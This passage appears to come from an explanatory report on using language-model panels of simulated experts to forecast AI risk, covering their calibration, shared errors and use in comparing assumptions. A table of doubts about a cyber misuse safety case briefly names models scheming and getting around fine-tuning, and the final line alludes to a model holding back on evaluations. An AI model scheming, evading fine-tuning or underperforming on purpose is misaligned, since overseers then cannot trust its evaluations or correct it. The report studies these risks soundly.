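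The researchers validated the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had appeared after the model's training data ended and had known outcomes. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on these questions, even though the humans could sometimes use more than six months of later news. The panel's forecasts were also more likely to be wrong when it was more divided, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

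Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 35 of the 100 events had happened, a forecaster who answered 35% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing which events were more likely. The panel gave fewer extreme probabilities than the humans, which may have helped its score in a similar way.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight reasons to doubt the cyber misuse template. They ran the whole process ten times.

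| Reason for doubt | Mean probability | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% | 6 |
| Evaluators may bias the tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 |
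| Evaluators can't see all enhancements to the model | 62% | 7 |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

Seven of the eight figures lie between 62% and 73%. These doubts may be about equally probable, or the panel may have given roughly two thirds to any worry that sounded sensible. Some of the doubts, as worded here, are too vague to score. For example, it is nearly certain that serious attacks *may* stay undisclosed, but much less certain that one will do so within a year and change the safety case's conclusion.

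### Are reproducible figures accurate?

The standard deviations show that GPT-4o-mini gives similar answers when asked again, but not that the answers are right, because all 50 experts have the same training and probably share many background assumptions.

Suppose all the copies share an error of 15 points on some question, and each role adds a random error of 10 points. A single copy would typically be wrong by

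√(15² + 10²) ≈ 18 points.

Averaging 50 copies reduces the random error to 1.4 points but does not reduce the shared error, so the panel's estimate is still off by about 15 points. Repeated runs would differ by only a point or two, which could make the estimate look very reliable.

Lorenz and Fritz found signs of this with newer models. On the ransomware questions, first-round estimates differed by 2.4 points between roles played by the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After a summary of the first round, the gap between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. An organiser who wants different background assumptions should therefore use several models instead of adding more roles.

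Lorenz and Fritz's panels did well on questions with known answers. Panels of five experts running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 saw other AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks and predicted a missing score. Their predictions were off by about 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, while guessing the average of the other scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions became nearly worthless, so the models were using real knowledge about particular systems. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the agent with the missing score was better than every agent the panel had seen. Safety assessors often face the same situation when they assess a new frontier model.

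The panels were also worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39–80% of the time. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues similarly found that simulated experts running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less uncertain than the humans. The simulated experts closely matched the humans on probabilities but gave lower estimates of total risk. Nobody has observed the true values, so the humans may have been the ones who were wrong.

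*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes simulated experts as promising if organisers use them in a structured process like the one for human experts. It adds that ForecastBench, which compares human and AI forecasters, has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

When comparing assessments, a language-model panel may be most useful for finding unstated conditions. In Lorenz and Fritz's version of the ransomware study, both panels estimated much lower ransoms than the human experts did. The briefing had listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who pay. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz stated that the question was only about victims who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human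 median.

A developer and a regulator could apply the same method to their own disagreement by running one panel twice, once with each side's list of assumptions. Both results might be wrong, but because the same model produced them, a large gap would suggest that the assumptions matter. This works only if the model responds about as strongly as it should to a changed assumption. Lorenz and Fritz tested this kind of sensitivity with evidence about benchmark scores, which is much easier to check than an assumption that a model did not hold back.
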